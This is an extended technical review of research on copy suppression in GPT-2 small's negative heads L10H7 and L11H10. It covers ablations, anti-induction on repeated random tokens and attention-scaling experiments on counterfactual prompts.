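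Related tokens have similar unembedding vectors, so a write against "prisons" will also lower the logit of "prison". But similarity alone does not easily explain why "prison" should fall further than "prisons". If the head wrote exactly along the negative of the source token's unembedding vector, a related token would fall further than the source only if its own vector were longer than the source's vector divided by the cosine of the angle between them. In the cases the researchers examined, the average cosine was 0.520, so a typical related token would need a vector almost twice as long as the source's. The researchers suggest that the head performs "semantic copy suppression", which targets a word in all its forms.

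The examples also affect what counts as suppressing the attended token. If the head attends to "prisons" but lowers "prison" more, measuring only the attended token will give the right sign but understate the effect on the prediction that mattered.

### How L10H7 finds the predicted word

Copy suppression also requires the QK circuit to match a prediction at the current position with an earlier occurrence of the predicted word. The researchers tested this with a second table:

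W_U × W_QK × MLP0(W_E)

Here each row is a token the model might predict, and each column is a token that might occur in the text. Each entry is the raw attention score when the query input is only the predicted token's unembedding vector and the key input is MLP0's output for the token in the text. The unembedding vector is a natural choice for the query because a component that directly promotes "love" has to write partly in the direction of that vector. If L10H7 works as the three steps describe, the highest score in the "love" row should be in the "love" column.

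The matching key had the highest score in its row for 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary. This test is harder than real text in that the matching key has to score higher than 50,256 others, while GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time. But it is also easier, because the query contains a single prediction and nothing else.

A simpler explanation to rule out is that the head's QK circuit just gives high scores to similar vectors. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the vector that promotes "love" as the next word is closely related to the vector that represents "love" in the text. A head that matched similar vectors might therefore match "love" with "love" without any special sensitivity to predictions. It would attend to earlier copies of the current word, as the duplicate token heads in the indirect object circuit do.

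As a control, the researchers replaced the unembedding vector in the query with the effective embedding of the same token, so that query and key were the same kind of vector. L10H7 did worse with this change, whereas a head that merely matched similar vectors should do at least as well. The median rank of the matching key was 1 with the unembedding in the query and between 64 and 79 with various forms of the embedding. L3H0, a duplicate token head, did better with an embedding in the query, where its median rank was 2, than with the unembedding, where it was about 1,900.

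So L3H0 mainly responds to the word at the current position, and L10H7 to the word the model is about to predict. L10H7 would still have some tendency to match a word with itself without a prediction, since its rank of 79 out of 50,257 in the control is far above chance. But that tendency is too weak to account for the result with the unembedding.

### Why the pattern looks like a copying head's

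These results explain why L10H7 is easy to mistake for a copying head. A copying head attends from "and" to "love" and updates the residual stream at "and" with a vector that promotes "love". L10H7 comes later and computes its query from the stream at "and", which now contains that vector. The query matches the key at "love", so L10H7 also attends from "and" to "love".

The two kinds of head should therefore look most alike when copying is strongest. If the earlier heads promote "love" more, L10H7's query will contain more of the "love" direction, and the head should attend more to that word. A thick line from L10H7 is thus a sign that the model was already predicting the word, and the head itself makes the word less likely.

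The name movers' QK weights are quite different from those of L10H7, even where their attention patterns are nearly the same. McDougall and colleagues ran their QK analysis on the name movers too, and no combination of query and key vectors gave the matching token a median rank better than 561. In the indirect object task, the name movers find "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, not by matching a prediction of "Mary".

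This also answers much of Wang and colleagues' open question about why the negative heads attend to IO. On the indirect object task, the later researchers broke down the difference between L10H7's attention scores for IO and S by the components that wrote to the query and key positions. The largest contributions came from the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 on the query side and from MLP0 on the key side. (The third name mover, L10H0, is in the same layer as L10H7, so it cannot affect L10H7's query.) The name movers promote "Mary", and L10H7 uses their output to find "Mary".

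Evidence from a different method shows the same contrast between copying and suppression. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) breaks down the output of whole attention layers instead of starting from a particular head. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. For layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the autoencoder used an average of 16 features per token. Each feature spans all 12 heads in the layer, and the length of each head's part estimates how much that head contributes to the feature.

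Kissane and colleagues found features in layer 10 that strongly lower the logit of a token already in the text. They traced these features' activation to earlier occurrences of the same token, with head L10H7 contributing most. In the later layers they also found name mover features, which likewise draw on earlier occurrences of a name but strongly raise its logit. The main contributors to these features were L9H9 and L9H6.

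This is useful support because the autoencoder was not trained to look for suppression, although two of the researchers had also worked on the copy suppression paper. But the evidence is qualitative, since Kissane and colleagues found the suppression features while inspecting a sample and did not measure how much of L10H7's output the features cover. They also suspected that their late-layer autoencoders were missing features for the negative name movers in the indirect object task, because replacing those layers' outputs with the reconstructions raised the logit difference.

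### The part of the query that remains unexplained

The table for the QK circuit uses idealised inputs, but McDougall and colleagues found that real inputs contain more than the idealised ones. They returned to the 5 per cent of predictions on which L10H7 helped most and selected the two tokens in each text that received the most attention, excluding the start marker. They then removed parts of the head's input and recomputed the attention.

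They first kept only the part of each key input that lay along the token's effective embedding. Attention weight fell by a median of 0.09, and by at least 0.19 in a quarter of cases. This loss was considerable, since the average weight in these cases was only 0.21. They then ran the model with each token able to attend only to itself and the start marker, and based the keys on the resulting residual stream at layer 10. The median fall was then 0.06, so some of what the effective embedding leaves out is information about the token itself that the layers after MLP0 add.

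The query is harder to explain. When the researchers kept only the part of the query input parallel to the attended token's unembedding vector, attention again fell in many cases. So a part perpendicular to that vector also helps L10H7 attend to the right word, but the researchers do not know what it represents.

This gap has a large effect on the output. In a further experiment, the researchers recomputed L10H7's whole attention pattern, using only the unembedding direction of each token in the text to set that token's score. They measured the result by KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another, and compared it with removing the head's direct effect. The recomputed pattern preserved 25 per cent of the head's effect. An ablation based on selecting tokens by how strongly the logit lens predicts them, without restricting what the query contains, preserves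 76.9 per cent. So L10H7 does mostly attend to predicted words, but it identifies them only partly by their unembedding directions.

The real L10H7 gave its greatest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the simpler version limited to unembedding directions, which missed cases where the head suppresses proper nouns and similar words. The researchers tried to fix this by adding the unembedding directions of related forms, such as "prison" for "prisons", and by fitting a scaling factor and a constant for each token in the vocabulary. The share preserved rose to 61 per cent. They tested this version on text not used for fitting, but it has about 100,000 fitted numbers, which measure how readily each token attracts attention but not why it does.

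Capitalised words remained a problem even then. The repaired version still gave a clearly different prediction from the original model in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of those 57, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which is far more often than capitalised words appear in ordinary text.

The unexplained component of the query seems to be part of copy suppression rather than a separate function of the head. The researchers tested this by changing each query in two ways. In one they kept only the part along the unembedding vector, and in the other only the part at right angles to it. If L10H7 had a separate reason for attending to some words, the first change should sometimes destroy the attention while the second leaves it almost untouched. Such cases were rare, and the two parts tended to matter on the same prompts.

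The indirect object task gives a similar result. The part of the name movers' output perpendicular to IO's unembedding vector contributed slightly more to L10H7's preference for IO than the part along it. Since the heads that promote the name also write this perpendicular part, it may be a further signal that accompanies a copied word. This fits poorly with the simplest account of copy suppression, in which L10H7 identifies the predicted word only by its unembedding direction.

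A study of L11H10 suggests that a negative head's query might carry information about the kind of word that fits the context, as well as about the particular word that earlier layers predict. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split each weight matrix in GPT-2 small into 6,144 simple components and labelled some of them by the text that activates them. On one indirect object prompt, the components that contributed most to L11H10's attention from "to" to "Mary" were query components active on prepositions and verbs, paired with a key component active on names. Deleting these components from the weights shifted the attention pattern.

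If L10H7's query contained something similar, that could help explain why the unembedding direction alone misses so many proper nouns. But Cao and colleagues examined a different head on a single sentence, and they acknowledge that their components are sometimes too broad. They found no component specific to "Mary" for the name mover L9H6, even though that head does distinguish "Mary" from other names. The label "prepositions, verbs" might also be too broad for what that component represents. The direction of L10H7's effect is well established, but without a full account of its query, nobody can yet work out from the weights and the text how strongly it will suppress a given word.

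## How much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression explains

The behavioural test on web text sampled only the predictions on which L10H7 helped most, so it could have missed other things the head does. McDougall and colleagues therefore ablated everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained across OpenWebText. If L10H7 mostly did something else, this ablation would change the model's predictions almost as much as removing the whole head.

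### An ablation that spares copy suppression

The researchers call the procedure copy suppression-preserving ablation. At each position in the text, it edits the head's output as follows:

1. Split the output into one vector per source token, each already multiplied by its attention weight.
2. Use the logit lens just before L10H7 to rank the source tokens by how probable the model finds each one as the next token. Keep the vectors from the top 5 per cent and mean-ablate the rest.
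3. Project each remaining vector onto the unembedding vector of its own source token, which removes everything at right angles to it.
4. Keep the projection only if it is negative, meaning that it lowers the source token's logit.

The QK part of the ablation selects the source tokens, and the OV part applies the projection with its sign rule. Researchers can use either part alone.

In "All's fair in love and", the current token is "and". The logit lens shows a strong prediction of "love", which is also a source token, so the procedure keeps its vector and replaces the vectors from "fair", "in" and the other words with averages. (Five per cent of such a short phrase is less than one token, but in a passage with 400 source tokens the procedure would keep 20.) It then reduces the "love" vector to its component along the unembedding vector of "love". L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", so this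 component is negative and the procedure keeps it. If the head also promoted "war" directly, the ablation would remove most of that part of its output. McDougall and colleagues note in the published version that the ablation deletes most of the head's dimensions but still captures the suppression of "love".

Because of the sign rule, the ablation tests the direction of the head's effect as well as its attention. If a copying head attended from "and" to "love", it would write a positive component along "love", and the ablation would delete it.

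### The 76.9 per cent result

To score the ablation, the researchers used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They compared the intact model's predictions with its predictions under the preserving ablation, and again with its predictions when they mean-ablated the head's whole direct effect. They averaged each divergence over the text and defined:

effect explained = 1 − (average KL under the preserving ablation / average KL under mean ablation)

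A score of 100 per cent would mean that the preserving ablation left every prediction unchanged, and a score of 0 per cent would mean that it changed the predictions as much as removing the head's direct effect does.

| Part of the ablation applied | Predictions included | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of source tokens only (QK) | All | 95.2% |
| Projection and sign rule only (OV) | All | 81.1% |
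| Both | All | 76.9% |
| Both | The 1% that change most when the head is removed | 88.1% |

The 95.2 per cent figure shows that, by this measure, nearly all of L10H7's effect comes through source tokens that are already among the model's likely predictions. Restricting what the head writes removes more of the effect than restricting the source tokens does. Some of the lost effect is probably suppression of related words, since projecting onto "prisons" preserves only part of what the head does to "prison".

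The score is higher on the predictions that the head changes most. These predictions also count for more in the average, so the other 99 per cent must together score below 76.9 per cent.

The 76.9 per cent is a score based on KL divergence, not the share of predictions on which the head performs copy suppression or the share of its output that consists of copy suppression. In the invented example from ordinary text, "love" had a logit of 3 before L10H7 lowered it by 2. Removing the head there gives a KL divergence of 0.35. Replacing it with a weaker head that lowered "love" by only 1 would give a divergence of 0.07, so the weaker head would score 79 per cent even though it lowers the logit by only half as much.

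This happens because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits, so halving the error cuts the divergence to about a quarter. If the preserving ablation missed the same share of the head's logit changes on every prediction, a score of 76.9 per cent would mean it reproduced about 52 per cent of them. Real errors vary between predictions, so the 52 per cent is only a rough guide.

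The paper's central claim is that copy suppression makes up "at least" 76.9 per cent of the head's role. The words "at least" allow for suppression that the ablation fails to capture. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the researchers' 2023 post about the project, describes how they developed the ablation. They tried a version on web text, looked for cases where it missed clear suppression of a copied word, adjusted it and tried again. They stopped once it seemed to capture everything that looked like copy suppression. The remaining 23 per cent is therefore less likely to be overlooked copy suppression than it would have been after a first attempt, though the process relied on the researchers' judgement of what copy suppression looks like.

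### Loss gives two different answers

KL divergence ignores which word actually came next, so it cannot show whether a change improved or worsened the model's prediction. McDougall and colleagues therefore calculated two more scores with the same formula, using changes in loss instead of KL divergence. The net score averages the signed changes, so increases and decreases can cancel, while the absolute score averages the sizes of the changes. The preserving ablation recovered 82 per cent of the net effect but only 45 per cent of the absolute effect.

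The net score measures how much of the head's benefit to the model remains when only copy suppression is kept. Removing L10H7's direct effect raises the average loss by about 0.010. With 82 per cent of the benefit recovered, the loss would rise by only about 0.002, so copy suppression accounts for most of the head's benefit.

But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the net score. If the ablation makes the loss 0.05 too high on one word and 0.05 too low on the next, the net error is zero, while the absolute score counts both. On individual predictions, the ablation reproduces less than half of L10H7's effect on the loss.

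McDougall and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to improbable words. If L10H7 lowers a word's probability from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, the KL divergence is only about 0.00015, but the loss rises by 0.69 if that word comes next. The preserving ablation probably discards such effects because it selects strongly predicted words. In their data, predictions with almost no KL divergence but a noticeable change in loss were indeed more common than the reverse.

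The squaring probably matters too. Small changes in loss are roughly proportional to changes in the logits, so one would expect the absolute score to be closer to 52 per cent than to the main figure of 76.9 per cent. This makes a result of 45 per cent less surprising.

Among the 1 per cent of predictions with the most extreme changes in loss, the absolute score rose to 73.3 per cent. The shortfall therefore comes mainly from the many predictions that L10H7 changes only a little. This supports the claim that the head has one main role in the predictions it affects strongly. In the rest, it could be doing something else, or its output could include small side effects that serve no function.

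### Many other heads also score above 50 per cent

A score of 76.9 per cent would mean little if every head could reach it. The researchers ran the same ablation on every head in layers 9 to 11, and L10H7 scored highest, but the QK and OV restrictions also recovered more than 50 per cent of the KL divergence for many other heads.

The selection of source tokens is probably too lenient to distinguish suppression from copying. A copying head often attends to words that earlier layers have already begun to predict, so it would keep much of its effect if only the most strongly predicted source tokens remained. The 95.2 per cent for L10H7 therefore doesn't distinguish the two without the evidence on whether the head raises or lowers the probability of the tokens it attends to.

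This weakens the main result, because zero is no longer the natural baseline. L10H7 still fits the description better than any other late head, but its lead over some of them is much smaller than 76.9 points. In the 2024 version, McDougall and colleagues say they are still working on stricter tests of the QK circuit, which they expect to recover less for other heads.

### What happens when the attention has to be rebuilt

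The preserving ablation uses L10H7's real attention weights, so the amount of attention each source token receives does not have to be predicted. The tests that rebuilt the attention from unembedding directions recovered only 25 per cent of the head's effect, or 61 per cent after adjustment.

Neither of these tests restricted the head's output, so the fairest comparison is with the 95.2 per cent from selecting source tokens, rather than 76.9 per cent. The drop from 95.2 to 25 per cent shows how much the preserving ablation depends on attention weights that nobody can yet derive from the predicted words alone.

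The paper draws two different conclusions from the 61 per cent. It first says the figure "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions". It then notes that most of the worst failures involved capitalised words, and suggests that the rebuilt pattern was missing cases of copy suppression rather than an entirely different task.

The second explanation fits the other evidence better. If L10H7 had a major function involving words that the model was not predicting, discarding 95 per cent of the source tokens should have removed more than 4.8 per cent of the head's effect. L10H7 could still have smaller functions. By the same rough square rule, a score of 95.2 per cent could leave about a fifth of the logit changes unexplained, and the 5 per cent of tokens that were kept may include some with quite low probabilities.

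### How a head can do harm so often and still help on average

L10H7 raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it, which is not unusual. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in layers 9 to 11 had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions in a random sample of web text. L8H10 and L9H5 harmed more than half, although both lowered the loss on average.

An average depends on the sizes of the gains and losses as well as on how many there are. Suppose that, out of 100 predictions, a head lowers the loss by 0.056 on 52 and raises it by 0.040 on 48. It would reduce the average loss by about 0.010, close to the measured direct effect of L10H7, while harming nearly half the predictions. (The individual numbers here are invented.)

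L10H7 does harm when it suppresses the word that comes next. This alone can hardly explain such an even split between help and harm, because lowering a single word's logit would help whenever a different word comes next.

In practice, the head also lowers the logits of words similar to the one it targets. If L10H7 suppresses "Beijing", it may lower the logit of "Shanghai" a little. A word loses probability whenever its logit falls by more than the probability-weighted average over the vocabulary, so the head could slightly raise the loss on "Shanghai" without having attended to it. Such side effects would cause many small harms, which would also fit the low absolute score, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

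Whether suppression lowers the average loss depends on how often earlier layers wrongly predict a repeat. In the "love" example, they give the repeated word a probability of 0.54, and L10H7 reduces it to 0.14. This lowers the loss by 0.62 if another word comes next and raises it by 1.38 if "love" does. The head therefore lowers the average loss if "love" comes next in fewer than about 31 per cent of such cases, but would raise it if "love" came next in 54 per cent of them, as the earlier layers predict.

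L10H7 can improve the model's output without predicting which word comes next, provided that the earlier layers are overconfident about repeated words. McDougall and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing the model's probabilities with how often its predictions are correct. Most heads increase it, but L10H7 reduces it. The researchers write in one sentence that removing the head makes the model underconfident, but this measurement implies the opposite, so the sentence may be a mistake. They caution that better calibration may be only a by-product of suppressing naive copying, not the reason the head formed.

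## Repeated random tokens: the attention pattern of induction with the opposite effect

In ordinary text, L10H7 can lower the loss by suppressing repeated words, because earlier layers predict repeats too confidently. Researchers can also build a text in which the repeat is always right, by drawing a sequence of tokens at random and showing it to the model twice. The first time through, earlier tokens don't help predict the next one, so if all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are equally likely, no model can average a loss below about 10.8. The second time, a model can predict nearly every token, but only by copying from the first pass.

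In the sequence "lamp river seven cloth mint lamp river seven cloth mint", the correct next token after the second "river" is "seven", because "seven" followed "river" the first time. An induction head attends from the second "river" to the first "seven" and raises the logit of "seven". An anti-induction head has the same attention pattern but lowers that logit.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that does two things on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). In natural text, a simple copying head might attend to an earlier word just because it would fit well as the next one, so the paper uses random tokens.

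The same paper describes two ways a head can match prefixes. In the models trained for the paper, a head in an earlier layer adds information about "river" to the position of the first "seven", and the induction head's query at the second "river" matches that information. The paper also reports evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head finds the first "river" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Neither method depends on which token follows "river".

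### Attention and output as separate scores

Researchers usually measure the attention pattern with an induction score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes it on a sequence of 1,000 common tokens shown twice:

I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), with i running from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here N is the length of the sequence before it repeats, and a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. In the five-word example, the second "river" is at position 7, so the formula uses the attention weight from there to position 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, the first "seven". A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention on the token that should come next. Because the score is an average of attention weights, it can't be negative and doesn't depend on the head's output.

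Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token to find whether the head raises or lowers it. A head can have a high induction score and still directly lower the logit of the token it attends to.

The two senses of "negative head" coincide in this test. A prefix-matching head always attends to the correct answer, so if it lowers the probability of the token it attends to, it also lowers the task score.

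### The original observation

Olsson and colleagues included heads of this kind in a list of unexplained curiosities. They found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, which they called "anti-copying prefix-search" heads. These heads appeared only in models with more than 16 layers, which in their series were the 24-layer and 40-layer models, with 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

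The copying score cannot establish that these heads suppress the token they attend to, although their name suggests it. The researchers computed the score on a separate sequence of 25 random tokens, without a repeat. They converted the head's output into changes in the logits, subtracted the mean change and set every negative value to zero. They then calculated the attended token's share of the remaining increases. This ratio runs from 0 to 0.5, and they rescaled it to run from −1 to 1.

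Setting the negative values to zero removes the evidence of suppression. If one head lowers the attended token by 5 relative to the mean and another leaves it at the mean, both have a ratio of 0 and a score of −1, provided each raises some other tokens. A head that raises the attended token can also have a negative score, since a ratio of 0.1 becomes a score of −0.6. A head whose output is unrelated to the attended token would probably score well below zero too, because its increases would be spread over many tokens.

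So a negative copying score shows that a head doesn't mainly copy. Olsson and colleagues found that the score agreed well with the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, but they compared the two in small attention-only models. The anti-copying heads were in large models, where they did not ablate heads. Their observation was promising, but it needed a measurement that kept the negative values.

Prefix-matching and copying scores can differ widely even among heads that do copy. Olsson and colleagues describe one head in the 40-layer model that copies text literally, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Another head, which helps with translation, scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. They guess that later layers process the translation head's output further, in which case its direct effect on the logits would be only part of what it does. The same could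 be true of an anti-copying head in the early layers of a deep model, but it is less of a concern for L10H7 and L11H10, which are close to the output.

### The two negative heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues drew 100 tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, showed GPT-2 small the sequence twice, and measured attention and output on the repeated sequence. L5H5 and L6H9, two of the induction heads in the indirect object circuit, had induction scores among the five highest of the model's 144 heads. Both were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to the correct next token. Most of the name movers and backup name movers also contributed positively to that token.

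The negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, made "seven" less likely. L10H7 mainly suppresses whatever token it attends to, so its consistently negative contribution to "seven" suggests that it attends from the second "river" to the first "seven", as an induction head does.

This result also shows that a model with fewer than 16 layers can have such heads, since GPT-2 small has 12. The smaller models that Olsson and colleagues trained may have lacked them. Those models handle position differently from GPT-2, and the copying score may also have missed any suppressing heads they had.

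Copy suppression would explain this attention pattern. By layer 10, the induction heads and the layer 9 name movers have already promoted "seven" as the prediction at the second "river". L10H7 can use that prediction to attend to the earlier "seven", which produces the attention pattern of prefix matching without L10H7 comparing prefixes itself.

| | Induction head | L10H7, if it is suppressing a predicted copy |
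|---|---|---|
| Attends from the second "river" to | The first "seven" | The first "seven" |
| Finds that token by | What came before it | The model's prediction of "seven" |
| Effect on the logit of "seven" | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Expected change in attention if earlier layers stop predicting "seven" | Little | A large fall |

The last row suggests an experiment in which researchers ablate the heads that promote "seven" before layer 10 and check whether L10H7 still attends to that token. A head that did its own prefix matching and had a negative output would still attend there, provided the ablation spared the earlier heads it needs for matching. Without the ablation, the test cannot distinguish such a head from one that attends to tokens because earlier layers predict them.

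### Why random tokens rule out a rule about names

Repeated random tokens test whether L10H7's suppression depends on features of the indirect object task, where every suppressed word is a first name in a sentence about two people. Tokens drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary include few names and many word fragments, with no grammar to connect them. If the head still suppresses the next token, its behaviour cannot depend on names, grammar or who gives what to whom. Random tokens also rule out that the head suppresses a word because it fits badly in the sentence, since no token fits better than any other.

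The test favours L10H7 in one respect, because the head often fails to suppress function words, which are very common in ordinary text but which a uniform draw will rarely pick. The result therefore shows that suppression extends far beyond names, but it is a poor estimate of how often the head suppresses a word in ordinary text.

Repeated random tokens are also a poor test of how useful the head is, because the repeated token is always the correct prediction and suppressing it can only raise the loss.

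### A correlation across models

McDougall and colleagues compared the two tasks across heads from several model families, including GPT and Pythia. They gave each head an anti-induction score, for how strongly it suppresses the correct next token on repeated random tokens, and a copy-suppression score, for how strongly it suppresses the indirect object's name. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads where both were positive. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 ranked highest on both. They concluded that the heads' negative behaviour is not specific to the indirect object task.

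This comparison is more informative because the two tasks require different attention patterns. The sentence about Mary and John ends in "to", and the earlier "to", in "went to the store", was followed by "the". A head that only matched prefixes would attend to "the", not "Mary". In both tasks, however, earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, so a head that suppresses that token in both is probably responding to the prediction.

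Still, a correlation across heads cannot show that they all work in the same way. McDougall and colleagues report it only for heads that suppress on both tasks, which leaves out heads that suppress strongly on one task but not the other, and those would be the best evidence against a shared mechanism. Output size could also produce some of the correlation. Both scores grow when a head writes more strongly, so among the heads included, those with large outputs would tend to score high on both tasks, whatever determines where they attend.

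Two heads might also detect the same prediction from different signals. One could match the unembedding direction of the predicted token, and the other could match some other trace that the copying heads leave in the residual stream. Even for L10H7, the unembedding direction accounts for only part of the attention. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in the larger models. The evidence for copy suppression in L10H7 comes from tests of its weights and from ablations, so it doesn't depend on the correlation, but the correlation is much of the evidence for most of the other heads in the comparison.

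### Selecting induction heads by attention alone

Some recent work identifies induction heads without checking what they write. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses prefix-matching scores, computed on 50-token sequences repeated four times, as a proxy. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high prefix-matching score is enough to identify an induction head. It cites an earlier pruning experiment that removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first. Total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some extent and that the copying score distinguishes poorly between them.

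The shortcut often picks the right heads. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, especially where prefix matching was strongest. But the pruning result concerns how copying is spread over a whole model, so it could easily miss a few heads that do the opposite.

A mistake of this kind could distort an ablation experiment. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* ablates heads in descending order of induction score, a common way to test what induction heads do. If the ablated heads include an anti-induction head, removing it makes the model more likely to repeat the sequence. This would offset part of the drop caused by removing the real induction heads, so the experiment would understate their contribution. Checking the sign of each head's output on the same sequences would catch this error with little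 extra work.

### Another meaning of "anti-induction"

McDougall and colleagues coined the term "anti-induction head" as a shorter name for the anti-copying heads of the 2022 paper. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, use "anti-induction" for copying a sequence backwards. In their version, the model sees "lamp river seven cloth mint" followed by "mint cloth seven river lamp". After the second "seven", the correct next token is "river", and a head that copied backwards would raise the logit of "river".

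Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and mixed short copying exercises into the training text, some forwards and some backwards. The anti-induction scores stayed near zero at every size, even in models trained on the backward exercises. GPT-2 small has two heads that suppress copies, and the smallest of Sabry and Belz's models has the same 12 layers with 12 heads each. Their scores don't imply that such heads fail to form in models this small, because they don't use "anti-induction" in the earlier sense.

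## False statements in the prompt: more attention to a word makes it less likely

When a prompt repeats a sequence of random tokens, the repeated token is always the right answer, so a head that suppresses copying can only hurt performance. If a prompt instead makes a false statement and then begins the same statement again, the model gets the answer wrong by copying the earlier word. A head that lowers that word's probability therefore improves the task score, although it affects the word it attends to in the same way as before.

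Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or produce "Apple", the answer it learned in training. They built 10,000 of these prompts from CounterFact, a public dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives. In 96 per cent of them, GPT-2 small gave the false word a higher probability than the true one.

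### Heads on both sides attend to the false word

Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to track the logits of the two words across layers. After the fifth layer, the false word's logit is higher than the true word's, and the gap keeps growing, mainly because of the attention layers. To find the heads responsible, they took each head's direct contributions to the two logits at the final "by" and subtracted the true word's from the false word's. A positive difference means the head favours "Google".

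L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 were among the heads that most favoured the false word. The first three are the name movers from the indirect object task. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true word most strongly, supplying 33 per cent and 37 per cent of all the head contributions in that direction.

L10H7 and L11H10 favour "Apple", but they attend mainly to "Google", as the copying heads do, rather than to "iPhone", where the early layers gather information about the true answer. They lower the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the model. They don't also raise "Apple", whose logit in their output is below the average for their layers. Ortu and colleagues suggest that lowering the false word may be easier to learn than raising the true one. That seems plausible, because a head that reads from the position of "Google" gets information about "Google" and would need some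 other source to promote "Apple".

L10H7 lowers the false word's logit more than L11H10 does, but its share of the opposition is smaller. The shares depend on the difference between the two words' logits, so L10H7 must also give the true word a lower logit than L11H10 does, by at least 0.08 on average. This would fit the finding from web text that L10H7 also suppresses words related to the one it attends to, since the true and false answers are usually of the same kind, such as two companies or two languages.

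Ablating both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13 per cent to 0.65 per cent. So most of the few true answers depend on these heads, but at their normal strength the heads rarely lower the false word's probability enough for the model to give the true one.

### Multiplying one attention weight by five

Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the two heads by editing one number in each:

new weight on "Google" = k × old weight on "Google"

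The weight is the attention from the final "by". The researchers choose the factor k and multiply the weight by it after the softmax, leaving every other weight unchanged. If L10H7 puts a weight of 0.4 on "Google" and 0.6 on all the other positions together, a factor of 5 changes these to 2.0 and 0.6, so the weights no longer add up to 1. Raising the raw score before the softmax would instead have taken the extra weight from the other positions, and the weight on "Google" could never have exceeded 1.

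When the researchers multiplied the attention to the false word by 5 in L10H7 and L11H10, the share of prompts on which the true word won rose from 4 per cent to about 50 per cent. This changed two of the 33,264 attention values that GPT-2 small computes for such a prompt. On an attention map, the line from "by" to "Google" would become five times as thick in both heads, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model now relies more on the false statement and will repeat "Google" more often. That prediction should be right for a copying head such as L9H9.

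The formula for a head's contribution explains the result. The edit multiplies the attention weight without changing the write, which is negative on "Google" for these heads. If their whole effect on the false word comes from that position, multiplying the attention by 5 lowers the word's logit by a further 4 × (1.13 + 1.05), or about 8.7. The real drop is probably smaller, because when L10H7 suppresses the word more strongly, L11H10 has less left to suppress.

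In the invented example of head B and "Mary", B could lower the probability of "Mary" only to 0.80, because its attention weight could not normally exceed 1. The edit would exceed that limit by multiplying B's weight of 0.8 by 5. The resulting weight of 4 would lower the logit of "Mary" to −3.6 and its probability to 0.01.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether multiplying the attention weights of any heads would disturb the model enough to stop it repeating the prompt. They edited randomly chosen heads in the same layers, using four random draws. At factors up to 10, GPT-2 small still mostly gave the false word. Above 10, it sometimes gave neither the true nor the false answer. The rise in true answers therefore depends on which heads the researchers edit.

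A weakness of this control is that a random head may barely attend to the false word, so multiplying that attention by five would still leave very little. A stricter control would use heads that attend to "Google" as strongly as L10H7 does. The name movers are the obvious candidates, and strengthening them should make the false word more likely.

Some heads that attend to the false word copy it, while others make it less likely. In *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025) found that strengthening the second group improved factual accuracy, and that then weakening the copying heads improved it further.

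### Higher factors and different sentences

Campregher and colleagues reran the experiment at several factors and varied the sentences. One variant splits the statement into two sentences, as in "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." The table shows how many of 10,000 prompts received the true answer. A factor of 0 removes the two heads' attention to the false word, and a factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged.

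| First sentence, then second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, then plain | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| "Consider", then "Consider" | 6 | 45 | 267 | 2,896 | 4,481 | 61 |
| "Consider", then plain | 506 | 2,186 | 4,895 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |

In the first row, a factor of 0 gives 65 true answers, which matches the 0.65 per cent that Ortu and colleagues reported for ablating both heads. Unless their ablation was this same edit, the match implies that the heads affect the task almost entirely through their attention to the false word.

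At a factor of 100, the true answer nearly disappears and the model mostly produces some third word. This is consistent with the two heads' output swamping everything else in the residual stream. The final normalisation divides the whole stream by its size, so one very large vector shrinks the influence of all the others, including whatever was promoting "Apple". The heads can make "Google" less likely, but another part of the model has to supply the right answer.

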